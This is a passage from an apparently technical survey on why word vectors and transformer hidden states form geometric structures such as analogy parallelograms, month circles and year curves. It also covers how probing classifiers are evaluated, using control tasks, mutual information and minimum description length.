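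The spectrum of the PMI matrix counts against their main assumption, that word vectors are isotropic (have no preferred direction). If they were, the matrix would have d equal eigenvalues, but Korchinski and colleagues show that the eigenvalues vary widely. A model would also learn all directions at the same time, whereas word2vec learns the strongest first, and its leading directions match recognisable topics. Arora and colleagues did find a fairly even spread in their own vectors, but Mimno and Thompson found that ordinary word2vec vectors lie in a narrow cone. The attribute model doesn't require isotropy, because each attribute can have a different strength.

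Carl Allen and Timothy Hospedales proposed another derivation in 2019, based on paraphrase. In their account, the analogy works because the text around *king* and *woman* together resembles the text around *man* and *queen* together. Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs they needed appeared within the same five-word window, yet word2vec trained with that window solved analogies about as well as expected. For analogies where they could measure the similarity, they ranked the supposed paraphrase against all 100 million possible word pairs. Its rank was typically in the millions, much too low for the similarity to explain the analogies.

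### What analogy tests measure

The standard test exaggerates how good the parallelograms are, which affects all these theories. To complete "*a* is to *a** as *b* is to what?", it computes b + (a* − a) and returns the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result, excluding *a*, *a** and *b*. When Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, allowed these three words as answers, the test returned *b* in 93% of cases and *a** in 5%.

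Even with those words excluded, the arithmetic is sometimes unnecessary. For plurals, choosing the nearest neighbour of *b* was right 70% of the time, because *bananas* is already close to *banana*. Taking the step in the wrong direction was still right 45% of the time. Reversing the questions should make no difference if the steps are parallel, but accuracy on American cities and their states fell from 69% to 17%. The steps in that relation cannot all be equal, because if the same step led from both *Sacramento* and *Los Angeles* to *California*, the two cities would have the same vector.

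Nearest neighbours don't account for everything, however. Across the 14 categories, the full arithmetic averaged 60% with a five-word window, against 24% for the nearest neighbour of *b*. Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, set out to measure the steps directly. For "*France* is to *Paris* as *China* is to what?", they split the score of *Beijing* into three parts:

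- the similarity of *China* to *Beijing*
- the similarity of the step from *France* to *Paris* to the step from *China* to *Beijing*
- the similarity of *China* to the step from *France* to *Paris*

The similarity of *China* to *Beijing* is usually the largest of these. Steps can also be roughly parallel when the pairs are mismatched. If all countries lie in one region and all capitals in another, the step from *France* to *Beijing* points in roughly the same direction as the step from *France* to *Paris*. Fournier and colleagues therefore shuffled the pairs and measured how often two true steps are more parallel than two shuffled ones. Several standard sets of word vectors did better than chance.

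So the regularity is real but weak. As Fournier and Dunbar note, two steps for the same relation are usually closer to perpendicular than to parallel. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, also found that parallelograms match human judgements better for some relations than for others. The attribute model allows for imperfect parallelograms once it includes noise. But Korchinski and colleagues compared it with Wikipedia on the standard benchmark, so their scores share the flaw that Linzen identified, as do the analogy scores in the previous section. A better test would measure how parallel the steps are and compare that with the noise in real co-occurrences.

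### Months and years

Some words, such as *April*, name a point on a continuum rather than a combination of attributes with two values. For such words, Karkada and colleagues assume translation symmetry, which means that co-occurrence, relative to chance, depends only on how far apart the two words are on the continuum. *January* and *March* should then have the same M* as *June* and *August*. On English Wikipedia, the assumption holds well for months and years. M* falls roughly exponentially as the interval between two months grows, and varies little between pairs with the same interval.

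Symmetry of this kind leads directly to sine waves. Number the months from 0 to 11 and write C(m) for the value of M* between months m apart, counting around the year. Now take a wave with n cycles per year, cos(ωj) for month j, where ω = 2πn/12. Multiplying the table of M* values by this wave gives, for month i,

Σ_m C(m) cos(ω(i + m)) = cos(ωi) Σ_m C(m) cos(ωm) − sin(ωi) Σ_m C(m) sin(ωm)

The last sum is zero, because C(m) is the same in both directions and the sine changes sign. What remains is the original wave times λ_n = Σ_m C(m) cos(ωm), so the wave is an eigenvector of the table. The same argument works for sin(ωj), with the same eigenvalue. Since a word's coordinates are eigenvector entries multiplied by the square root of the eigenvalue, the vector for month t, after subtracting the average of all twelve, is

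√(1/6) × (√λ₁ cos(2πt/12), √λ₁ sin(2πt/12), √λ₂ cos(4πt/12), √λ₂ sin(4πt/12), …)

The first two coordinates trace out a circle.

Suppose C is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance. The eigenvalues are then 1.98 for one cycle per year, 0.98 for two and 0.61 for three. The slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues, so a two-dimensional plot of the months shows a circle. Adding a third coordinate with two cycles per year bends the circle up and down twice, into a saddle shape. Karkada and colleagues found this shape in vectors from Wikipedia. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also followed the predicted waves.

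Years don't wrap around, so the table has edges and the argument above fails. For an exponential decline, exp(−|x − y|/σ), there is another way to find the eigenvectors, with the years rescaled to run from −1 to 1. Applying the operation 1 − σ² d²/dx² to this function gives zero everywhere except at x = y. This turns the eigenvector problem into the equation φ″ = −k²φ, which describes a vibrating string and whose solutions are sines and cosines. Conditions at the two ends determine the allowed frequencies k, which are no longer whole numbers of cycles. A wave with frequency k has an amplitude of

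√(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

so the slow waves again dominate. The two strongest produce an open, curved line, and the faster ones add ripples to it.

The vectors for the years 1700 to 2020, computed from Wikipedia, follow these curves, with kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they break the symmetry. Among the months, *May* is out of place because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they compute the main directions. Their formulas give the right frequencies and relative sizes for the waves but usually the wrong overall scale, because the derivation assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues.

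### Reading a coordinate from the waves

A linear probe can recover the year from a vector that contains only waves by adding them with suitable weights, as in a Fourier series, to approximate a straight line. The error is the part of the line that the missing high-frequency waves would have contributed.

For a finely divided cycle, the wave with n cycles accounts for 6/(π²n²) of the variance of the coordinate. A probe therefore leaves 39% of the variance unexplained when it receives the two slowest components, 11% when it receives ten, and 6% when it receives twenty. The error falls this slowly because the coordinate jumps from its highest value to its lowest where the cycle closes, and smooth waves fit jumps poorly. For a concept with D dimensions, Karkada and colleagues prove that the squared error falls at least as fast as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components. At that rate, halving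 the error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and about four times as many for a map.

The researchers tested the result on the years 1900 to 2020 by training linear probes on 60 randomly chosen years and measuring their error on 60 others. The training error fell at about the predicted rate, even though the proof assumes a cycle and this range of years has a start and an end. With around 60 components, the probe could fit the training years exactly, but its error on the test years rose sharply. A penalty on large weights removed this peak. The theorem explains why a good probe exists, but training on few examples won't necessarily produce it.

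### Deleting the relevant pairs

A natural guess is that models learn the relation between *king* and *queen* from sentences that mention both. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this by deleting such sentences and retraining word2vec. They used a corpus of web text with 3 billion words. In the strictest version, they deleted every sentence that contained any two words from a relation's word list, whether or not the two formed a pair. To keep each word about as frequent as before, they added two new sentences for each one they deleted, each containing one of the two words. These are some of the accuracies on analogies:

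| Relation | Original text | Strictest version |
|---|---|---|
| Family (*king*, *queen*) | 91.1% | 72.9% |
| Nationality (*Greece*, *Greek*) | 86.4% | 83.1% |
| Capitals of the world | 49.4% | 33.6% |
| Cities and states | 14.1% | 9.1% |
| Average of the six relations in the standard set | 51.9% | 42.7% |
| Opposites (*before*, *after*) | 27.6% | 35.1% |

Most of the accuracy survived the deletion, though the losses for capitals were substantial. In one new error, the model's top two answers to "*Australia* is to *Canberra* as *Spain* is to what?" were *Barcelona* and *Valencia*, with *Madrid* fifth. The model seems to have kept the link between a country and its major cities but lost what picked out the capital. Some of the remaining accuracy may therefore reflect the positions of whole classes of words rather than correct pairing, a distinction Fournier and colleagues make.

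The attribute model explains why deletion does so little damage. *King* gets its position on the male direction from its co-occurrence with every gendered word, of which *queen* is only one. Deleting all pairs that differ only in gender changes one cell in each row of the table. The effect of these changes grows at most with the square root of the number of words, while an attribute's eigenvalue grows with the number itself, so in a large vocabulary the leading eigenvectors and the word vectors built from them hardly change. When Korchinski and colleagues altered the same kind of cells in their Wikipedia table, accuracy on the affected analogies fell only slightly. Their change is milder than deleting sentences, because it sets a pair's co-occurrence to the chance rate instead of zero. But M* is −2 even for a pair that never co-occurs, so when the table uses M*, deleting sentences also changes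 each cell by a limited amount.

In a similar test, Karkada and colleagues set M* to zero for every pair of months in a table of 25,000 words, then computed 1,000-dimensional vectors from the table. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the dot products between their vectors came close to the deleted values.

The missing information comes from seasonal words. *Ski* occurs more often near *December* than near *August*, and *beach* and *hurricane* do the opposite. Suppose that each seasonal word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and that its probability at time t is P_i (1 + g(t − t_i)), where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If two words occur independently at any given time of year, averaging over the year gives

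P_ij = P_i P_j (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K(Δ) is the average of g(u) g(u + Δ). Co-occurrence then depends only on the distance between the two words in the calendar. Translation symmetry, which was an assumption before, is now a consequence of the seasons affecting many words at once. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, while the deletion affects only the 144 cells where months meet months. It can barely move the strongest waves.

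This argument depends on compression. Vectors long enough to reproduce the whole table would also reproduce its zeros. Shorter vectors keep only the strongest patterns, which come mostly from the rest of the vocabulary.

Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation on a much smaller table containing only the twelve months and ten highly seasonal words, again with all co-occurrences between months removed. The months still formed a circle, but when the number words from *one* to *seventeen* replaced the seasonal words, the months appeared in no clear order. Adding more non-month words improved the reconstruction, and seasonal words worked better than random ones. The researchers chose the seasonal words by how strongly the words' vectors aligned with those of the months, so the experiment shows that a few well-chosen words are enough to recover the circle, but not how many such words a typical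 text contains.

Real vocabularies contain both seasonal and gendered words. If season and gender affect co-occurrence independently, the PMI table splits into separate sets of directions, one for the waves and one for the attributes, so the circle and the parallelograms can coexist. Neither model covers hierarchies of concepts, such as *dog* being a kind of *animal*.

### Unevenly spaced places

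The formulas for months and years apply only to items at equal intervals. The derivation fails for American states because they are irregularly spaced, even if co-occurrence depends only on distance. Each row of the months' table is a shifted copy of the row above it, which is why multiplying the table by a wave returned the same wave. The rows for *Ohio* and *Nevada* are not shifted copies because the two states have neighbours at different distances. The eigenvectors are therefore not exact waves and have no known formula, and the bound on the decoding error does not apply. Maps also have edges, and even on a regular grid the calculated vectors distort the borders, though they reproduce the middle well.

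The order of the patterns should remain, with slow variation across the map first and finer variation later. To test this, Karkada and colleagues built a table for the 48 contiguous states in which M* falls exponentially with the distance between the states' centres, and found its eigenvectors numerically. The strongest eigenvectors vary gradually across the country, and the main directions in word vectors from Wikipedia look similar. This is weaker evidence than they have for months and years, because they chose the two parameters of the decline by eye and judged the match by comparing maps. Geography is the strongest pattern in the similarities between states in the actual vectors, but there are also patterns that distance doesn't explain.

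## Whether the same account covers transformer language models

The derivations in the last two sections apply to static word vectors. Karkada and colleagues propose that the hidden states of transformers inherit their geometry from the same pairwise co-occurrence statistics, but they have not proved it. Their case is that hidden states form the shapes that the word-vector formulas predict, that networks learn pairwise statistics before more complex ones, and that models with different designs and training tasks develop similar shapes.

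### Circles, curves and maps in Gemma

Their comparison uses Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google with about two billion weights and hidden states of 2,304 numbers. They gave it prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and "In the year 1776", and recorded the hidden state at the last token after each of the model's 26 layers. The months form a circle and the years form an open, rippled curve. Both curves and the tables of dot products resemble those calculated from co-occurrence counts in Wikipedia. For the 48 contiguous US states, they also used EmbeddingGemma, a smaller model that produces one vector per text. In both models, the main directions vary gradually across the map, as the theory predicts.

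Karkada and colleagues judged these matches by comparing plots, without a numerical score, and their description of the experiment omits which layer the main plots show. The hidden states also contain patterns unrelated to time or place. Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar hidden states because they end in the same digits. The strongest direction in the hidden states for US state names distinguishes two-token names, such as *West Virginia*, and the researchers left it out of their maps.

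A circle is also weak evidence for any particular cause. Any table whose values depend only on the distance between two months has the same waves as eigenvectors, whether the values come from co-occurrence or something else. A model that had learned to count forwards and backwards through the calendar might treat all months alike and therefore arrange them in a circle. The relative sizes of the eigenvalues do depend on the text. In the earlier example, where M* halved with each month of distance, the eigenvalue for the wave with two cycles per year was about half that for the wave with one. If M* fell by only a fifth per month, it would be 18% as large. Comparing this ratio in Gemma and in Wikipedia would test the theory better than comparing shapes.

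*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* does make a numerical comparison, for hierarchies such as *bird*, *animal* and *organism*. On average, M* falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps between two words in WordNet, a database of word relations. In a simple example, *organism* divides into *plant* and *animal*, *plant* into *flower* and *tree*, and *animal* into *bird* and *fish*. If M* halves with each step, then multiplying the table by a list with +1 for the three plant words, −1 for the three animal words and 0 for *organism* returns the same list times 1.5. The list is therefore an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1.5. The contrast between *flower* and *tree* alone has an eigenvalue of 0.75, as does the one between *bird* and *fish*, so the broad division between plants and animals is the stronger pattern.

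The test used many 15-word trees and measured how much the space spanned by the k leading directions overlaps with the predicted space, where 1 is perfect overlap and k/15 is chance. Word vectors computed from M* and the vectors of Gemma 2B, an older model, both scored much higher on these trees than on trees with shuffled labels. But the Gemma vectors are the output vectors, u_t in the prediction formula, which are the same in every context. The result therefore shows that next-token training can produce this geometry, but not that hidden states have it.

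### Which statistics a network learns first

Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, argue that a network trained on an artificial language learns each level of its hierarchical grammar once it has enough text to distinguish the correlations that this level creates between tokens from random fluctuations. It therefore learns the strongest and simplest correlations first. Karkada and colleagues cite this work and two others as evidence that language models learn pairwise statistics early, although one of the others, by Favero and colleagues, concerns diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. However, *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages* (2026) reports that transformers learned sparse grammars in a single step. They learned only dense grammars, which use many of the possible rules, one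 level at a time.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) tested Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. Pythia is a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. In each copy, they replaced the output of every attention head (one of several attention calculations that run in parallel in a layer) with an average that depends on which tokens are present but not on their order. They did this at the 1,000 most common tokens, which make up 65% of the text.

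Up to about step 100 of training, the replacement made almost no difference to the penalty for wrong predictions, though the penalty had already fallen by more than 3. What the models had learned so far didn't depend on word order. From about step 128, the replacement made predictions worse. This effect grew sharply through steps 1,000 to 2,000, when Pythia models learn to continue a repeated passage by copying what followed it the first time. The change came after the same amount of text in all three model sizes. At the end of training, the larger models made better predictions, but with the replacement all three did about equally well. The advantage of size therefore came from processing that depends on context.

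Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, offer a proof that helps explain the early phase. Their transformer has information about word positions, its layers compute only attention, and its weights start out very small. Let s be the number of training steps and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The output weights grow in proportion to sη. The weights that determine what attention passes on grow roughly as (sη)²/2, and those that determine which tokens it draws on grow as (sη)⁴/8. When sη is 0.01, these factors are 0.01, 0.00005 and about a billionth, so attention hardly distinguishes between tokens at first.

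All these weights come from counts of how often one token directly follows another, how often one token occurs anywhere before another, and how similar the tokens that precede two given words are. For this simplified transformer, the claim that pairwise statistics come first is a theorem, though these counts depend on word order and M* doesn't. The theorem covers only a very short period, at most 28 steps with 12 layers and texts of 4,096 tokens. In experiments by Im and colleagues, the formulas kept matching the learned weights for longer.

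Structure that a model learns early may not last. In Pythia, the average attention patterns barely change until training step 128, then reorganise quickly. A head's attention varies between token types by a factor of about 1.5 at first and more than 20 by the end of training. Tracking the representations of the months across Pythia's checkpoints would show whether their circle forms before the reorganisation and survives it.

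### Theories of next-token prediction

Other theorists leave the layers out and study what next-token prediction does to the vectors at the output. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, describe where training would lead if it went on indefinitely. Take a table with a row for each word and a column for each context in the training text. Enter 1 if the word ever follows the context and 0 if it never does, then subtract each column's average from its entries. Here is a small invented case:

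| | … grows roots is | … uses sunlight is | … hunts is | … lives in water is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rose | ½ | ½ | −½ | −¼ |
| oak | ½ | ½ | −½ | −¼ |
| dog | −½ | −½ | ½ | −¼ |
| shark | −½ | −½ | ½ | ¾ |

Singular value decomposition splits the table into pairs of patterns, one over the words and one over the contexts. The strongest pair has a singular value of 1.8 and almost exactly separates plants from animals. The next has a value of 0.7 and mainly separates *dog* from *shark*. After long training, the output vectors of words and the last hidden states of contexts align with these pairs, much as word2vec's vectors align with the eigenvectors of M*.

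The table records whether a word can follow a context, but not how often it does. Training can always reduce the penalty further by lowering the scores of words that never occur, so the gap between their scores and those of words that do occur grows without limit. This gap eventually outweighs the finite differences between common and rare continuations. Doubling the number of times *oak* follows a context would therefore change M* but not the directions in this limit. The theory connects the geometry to the text through a different statistic from the one Karkada and colleagues use.

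Its assumptions are also far from practice. It treats features as unconstrained, so training can place each context's vector anywhere, regardless of the network's architecture. It also requires at least as many dimensions as words, whereas Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions for a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. Finally, the centred table only stands in for the exact limit, a substitution Zhao and Thrampoulidis justify by proof in symmetric cases and by experiment elsewhere.

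Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, explain why steps such as the one from *king* to *queen* are parallel. In their model, a context settles some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the next token settles them all. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the person is royal but leaves gender open. By the prediction formula, the log odds of *queen* against *king* are h · (u_queen − u_king). Suppose that these odds equal the odds of *woman* against *man* in every context that leaves gender open. Then

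h · (u_queen − u_king) = h · (u_woman − u_man)

for each of those contexts, and the two steps are equal along every direction that the contexts' vectors span.

Real odds rarely match so exactly, so Jiang and colleagues add an argument about gradient descent, which trains the network through small adjustments. When a context settles the gender, one word of each pair has a probability of zero, and the model can approach zero only by lengthening the difference between the two output vectors. As this difference grows, its direction converges to the one that separates the "male" contexts from the "female" contexts by the widest margin. That direction is the same for *king* and *queen* as for *man* and *woman*, so the two differences become parallel whatever the odds. The proof covers only this part of the training problem, with the context vectors held fixed. In their simulations, linear structure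 appeared even when the dependencies between concepts were random. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) also derives linear representations from hidden concepts, but allows each concept to have more than two values.

Steps in trained networks are usually far from perfectly parallel. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how parallel they become in a linear network, which only multiplies and adds. They assume two yes-or-no concepts, a squared-error penalty, and output weights that are always the best ones for the current features. What makes the steps diverge is the product of the two concepts, like *royal × male* in the previous section. Let ν be the strength of this product relative to the concept itself, with ν_x for the inputs and ν_y for the targets. At the end of training, the cosine between the two steps is

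(1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y))

For example, the cosine is 0.67 with ν_x = 0.5 and ν_y = 0.08. It is 1 if the product is missing from either the inputs or the targets. When the weights start very small, the cosine first rises almost to 1 and stays there for a long time before falling to its final value.

Yang and colleagues also prove that two common nonlinear functions make the steps less parallel. They tested this on Gemma 4 E2B with 18 relations between languages, each with 80 word pairs such as *man* and *hombre*. Removing the nonlinear function from the calculation just before the last hidden state made the steps more parallel for all 18 relations. This supports their account of what nonlinear functions do, but it isn't evidence about where the directions come from.

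### What attention and context change

Adler and colleagues measured how much attention contributes to the average hidden state of each token type. Starting from the token's starting vector and the model's trained weights, they predicted this average at every layer, with different replacements for attention. These are the cosines between predicted and actual averages, over all layers:

| Replacement for attention | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
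|---|---|---|
| The model's average attention between each pair of tokens | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Co-occurrence within five words | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| No information from other tokens | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Co-occurrence improves on the last row by about 0.04 in both models, and average attention improves on it by 0.11 and 0.14, so co-occurrence reproduces between a quarter and a third of what average attention adds. Every row uses the trained weights, which may themselves reflect co-occurrence, so the comparison covers only what the layers do to the vectors. Within that limit, it is evidence against the idea that co-occurrence alone determines the geometry of hidden states.

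Averages also hide the effect of a particular context. Karkada and colleagues found that when the prompt is just the ambiguous word *May*, it stays off the circle of months in every layer of Gemma, as it does in static word vectors. When *May* follows "The month of the year is", it moves towards its proper place over successive layers. The formulas correctly predict where an unambiguous month belongs, but they don't explain how the model gets *May* there. An explanation would need separate statistics for the month and the verb, and an account of how attention selects between them.

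### Other explanations of the same shapes

Some of the resemblance between word2vec and transformers might come from their design. Both compute predictions from dot products, so the simplest way for a property to affect the prediction is to lie along a direction. Jiang and colleagues conclude that linear structure doesn't depend on the architecture, but their model includes the same output step. To separate the effects of design and data, one could train networks with different output steps on the same text, then train a single design on texts with different statistics. Whichever change alters the geometry more would indicate the more important cause.

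Gradient descent may also explain the parallel steps. In the attribute model from the previous section, the steps are parallel only if gender affects co-occurrence in the same way for *king* as for *man*. The second argument by Jiang and colleagues doesn't require this, as long as some contexts rule out one gender. Training a model on artificial text in which gender affects the two words in unrelated ways could therefore distinguish the two explanations. If the steps were still parallel, the training procedure would be responsible.

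The geometry could also exist because it is useful. Park and colleagues argue that a model should be able to change *bird* to *fish* without affecting *animal*, so the step from a general concept to a more specific one should be perpendicular to the general concept's vector. In Gemma, these angles are close to 90 degrees. But *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* finds nearly the same angles in vectors computed only from the exponential decline of M*, so the angles can't show which explanation is right.

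Shai and colleagues proposed the most developed rival account in 2024, arguing that transformers track the hidden state of whatever process produces the text. An ideal predictor keeps a probability for each possible state of that process and updates it after every token. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from simple artificial processes and recovered these probabilities from the transformers' activations with a linear map. For the months, the hidden state might be the time of year. Both accounts then predict a circle, since Karkada and colleagues also derive the symmetry of the months from a hidden time of year that affects many words.

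The two accounts lead to different predictions for a source that repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third bit, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Any two bits are independent, so M* is zero for every pair and pairwise statistics predict no structure. A predictor that tracks the source can still get every third bit right. Shai and colleagues tested a source of this kind and recovered its states, though only by combining several layers. Transformers can therefore form such geometry without pairwise statistics. It is less clear whether they do so for the months of the year, because natural text has strong pairwise statistics and Pythia's early training depends on them.

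Karkada and colleagues deleted the co-occurrences between months only from the tables used to build word vectors, not from a transformer's training text. A decisive test would be to train a transformer on text in which every pair of seasonal words, including the months, co-occurs at the chance rate, but longer combinations of words still indicate the time of year. If the model's representations of the months still formed a circle, pairwise statistics could not be the cause.

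## What a successful probe does and does not show

The previous section compared hidden states with word vectors mostly using plots. Most published claims about what hidden states contain rely instead on probes, which are small models that predict a property from a vector. The evidence for a claim that a model represents grammar, meaning or facts is often a probe's accuracy.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the general definition. Write h = f_ℓ(x) for the vector that layer ℓ of a language model f computes for an input x, and z for a property of x. A probe is a function g that takes h and guesses z. Researchers fit g to labelled examples while f stays frozen, then count how often g is right about other examples. The simplest common choice is a linear probe:

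p(z | h) = softmax(Ah + b)

Each possible label gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in h plus a constant. The softmax turns the scores into probabilities, as in next-token prediction. A multilayer probe puts one or more nonlinear steps between h and the scores. Other probes predict a number instead of a label, or predict how two words are related from their vectors. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) probes for a property of a whole sentence using the hidden state at the last token, either from one layer or from all layers joined into one long vector.

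### One experiment, step by step

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo for parts of speech. ELMo is a language model from 2018 that reads each sentence in both directions, using two layers on top of static word vectors. The experiment went like this:

1. Take the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text in which every word has one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. Use 39,832 sentences for training, which contain 950,028 words, and set the rest aside.
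2. Run ELMo on each sentence and save the first layer's vector for every word. Each vector has 1,024 numbers. ELMo's own weights never change.
3. Train the probe. The table A has 45 rows of 1,024 weights, or 46,080 in all. Training adjusts A and b to lower the same penalty as in next-token prediction, with the correct tag in place of the next token.
4. Give the probe the vectors from 1,700 sentences that it did not train on, and compare its best guesses with the tags.

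The linear probe was right on 97.2% of the 40,117 words, which leaves about 1,100 errors. The score may be slightly too high, because Hewitt and Liang also used the 1,700 sentences containing these words to decide when to stop training.

Part of speech is therefore decodable from ELMo. The sentence "ELMo represents parts of speech" says more than that, and it needs several other things to be true:

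- The accuracy comes from the vectors and not from what the probe learned during its own training.
- The vectors offer something that the plain text does not.
- The probe detects part of speech itself and not something that usually goes with it.

### Did the probe learn the task?

A probe with enough capacity could memorise that *the* is a determiner and *runs* is usually a verb, and would then only need to recognise which word a vector belongs to. Hewitt and Liang measured this capacity with a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, drawn at the frequencies of the real tags, and kept it the same in all sentences. If *runs* was assigned "adjective", every *runs* in the corpus was tagged as an adjective. Because the tags are random, a probe can succeed only by memorising them word by word. The memorised tags also help it on held-out sentences, since most of the words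 there also occur in the training sentences.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones:

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
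| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the probe raised its score on real tags by 0.1 points and its score on random tags by 21.6. A probe that can learn almost any assignment of tags to words would also do well on the real tags, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units barely lowered the score on real tags. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered the two-layer probe's selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

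The probes also made different errors. In company names such as *Environmental Systems Co.*, the multilayer probe often labelled *Systems* a plural proper noun, though it is tagged as singular in the Treebank. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe itself combined separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a name.

Selectivity has its own problems. A probe that can memorise random tags has not necessarily memorised the real ones. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, add that the control task gives each word exactly one tag, whereas in real language a word like *love* can be a noun or a verb. They also question penalising a probe for memorising, since learning words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe based on prompting the language model scored 74.48% on random tags,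 only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. A random tag depends only on the word, and the vector carries information about which word it belongs to, so the control score partly measures how easily a probe can read the word's identity from the vector.

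The linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). The probe may be more accurate on the first layer only because that layer makes each word's identity easier to recover.

### No vector holds more than the sentence

Pimentel and colleagues also raised a more fundamental objection. They take probing to be an attempt to measure mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

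I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the average uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for somebody who knows R. The difference between them is the mutual information, I(T; R). According to the data-processing inequality, no calculation on data can increase the data's information about anything else. A language model computes R from the sentence S, so I(T; R) cannot exceed I(T; S). If no two words in context ever get exactly the same vector, one could in principle recover S from R. Then I(T; S) cannot exceed I(T; R) either, so the two are equal.

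The assumption that different sentences get different vectors is mild, because there are vastly more possible vectors than sentences. But it implies that hidden states contain as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, and this holds for every layer, for an untrained network that keeps sentences distinct, and for a scheme that simply numbers all sentences. On this view, looking for syntax in hidden states is pointless, because even a perfect probe would reveal facts about English and none about the model. The usual advice to keep probes simple also fails. A probe's average penalty on new data can overestimate H(T | R), the uncertainty about the syntactic label given the representation, but can never underestimate it. The probe with the lowest penalty therefore gives the best estimate, whatever its size.

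They then trained the best probes they could find on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages, and compared them with probes on fastText, a set of static word vectors. In English, the fastText vectors reduced uncertainty about a word's part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.39, and BERT's hidden states reduced it to 0.23. BERT beat fastText in only five of the languages. For dependency labels, which name the grammatical relation between two words, BERT's advantage was largest in English, where uncertainty fell from 4.48 bits to 1.00 with fastText and to 0.45 with BERT.

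Pimentel and colleagues report that BERT provides at most 12% more information than the fastText baseline. That 12% is a share of the total uncertainty, most of which is removed by knowing the words alone. But BERT removes more than half of the uncertainty that fastText leaves about English dependency labels. In several languages, BERT did worse than fastText at predicting parts of speech, which the theory rules out for perfect probes. The trained probes were evidently imperfect, and the results depended partly on how easily a probe could learn from a vector.

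Pimentel and colleagues' argument is sound as a claim about mutual information, but it shows that mutual information is the wrong quantity to measure, because it ignores how hard the information is to decode. They themselves recommend that future work define ease of extraction.

### Measuring ease of extraction

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort a probe needs. Imagine a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states, while only the sender has the tags. Without a probe, each of the 45 tags costs log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, and the whole training set costs about 5,100 kilobits. In the method they call online coding, the sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags at full price. Both sides then train the same probe on those tags and use it to encode the next 0.1%. A tag to which the probe gives a probability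 of 0.9 costs −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits. They retrain at 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.8% and so on until everything has been sent. The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(block i + 1)

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, K is the number of possible tags and p_i is the probe trained on everything up to block i. A probe that learns the pattern from few examples saves bits early. A second method, variational coding, instead adds the cost of sending the probe's weights. The two gave similar results. These are the accuracies and variational code lengths for ELMo with a two-layer probe, where layer 0 is the static input:

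| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but needs a much longer code for them. Of ten probe designs, eight were more accurate on the random tags at this layer, but none had a shorter code for them. Variational coding also prunes units that the probe doesn't need. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units, the probe on layer 1 kept 55 and 35 units for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random ones. This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion of large probes, and the method doesn't require choosing a probe size by hand.

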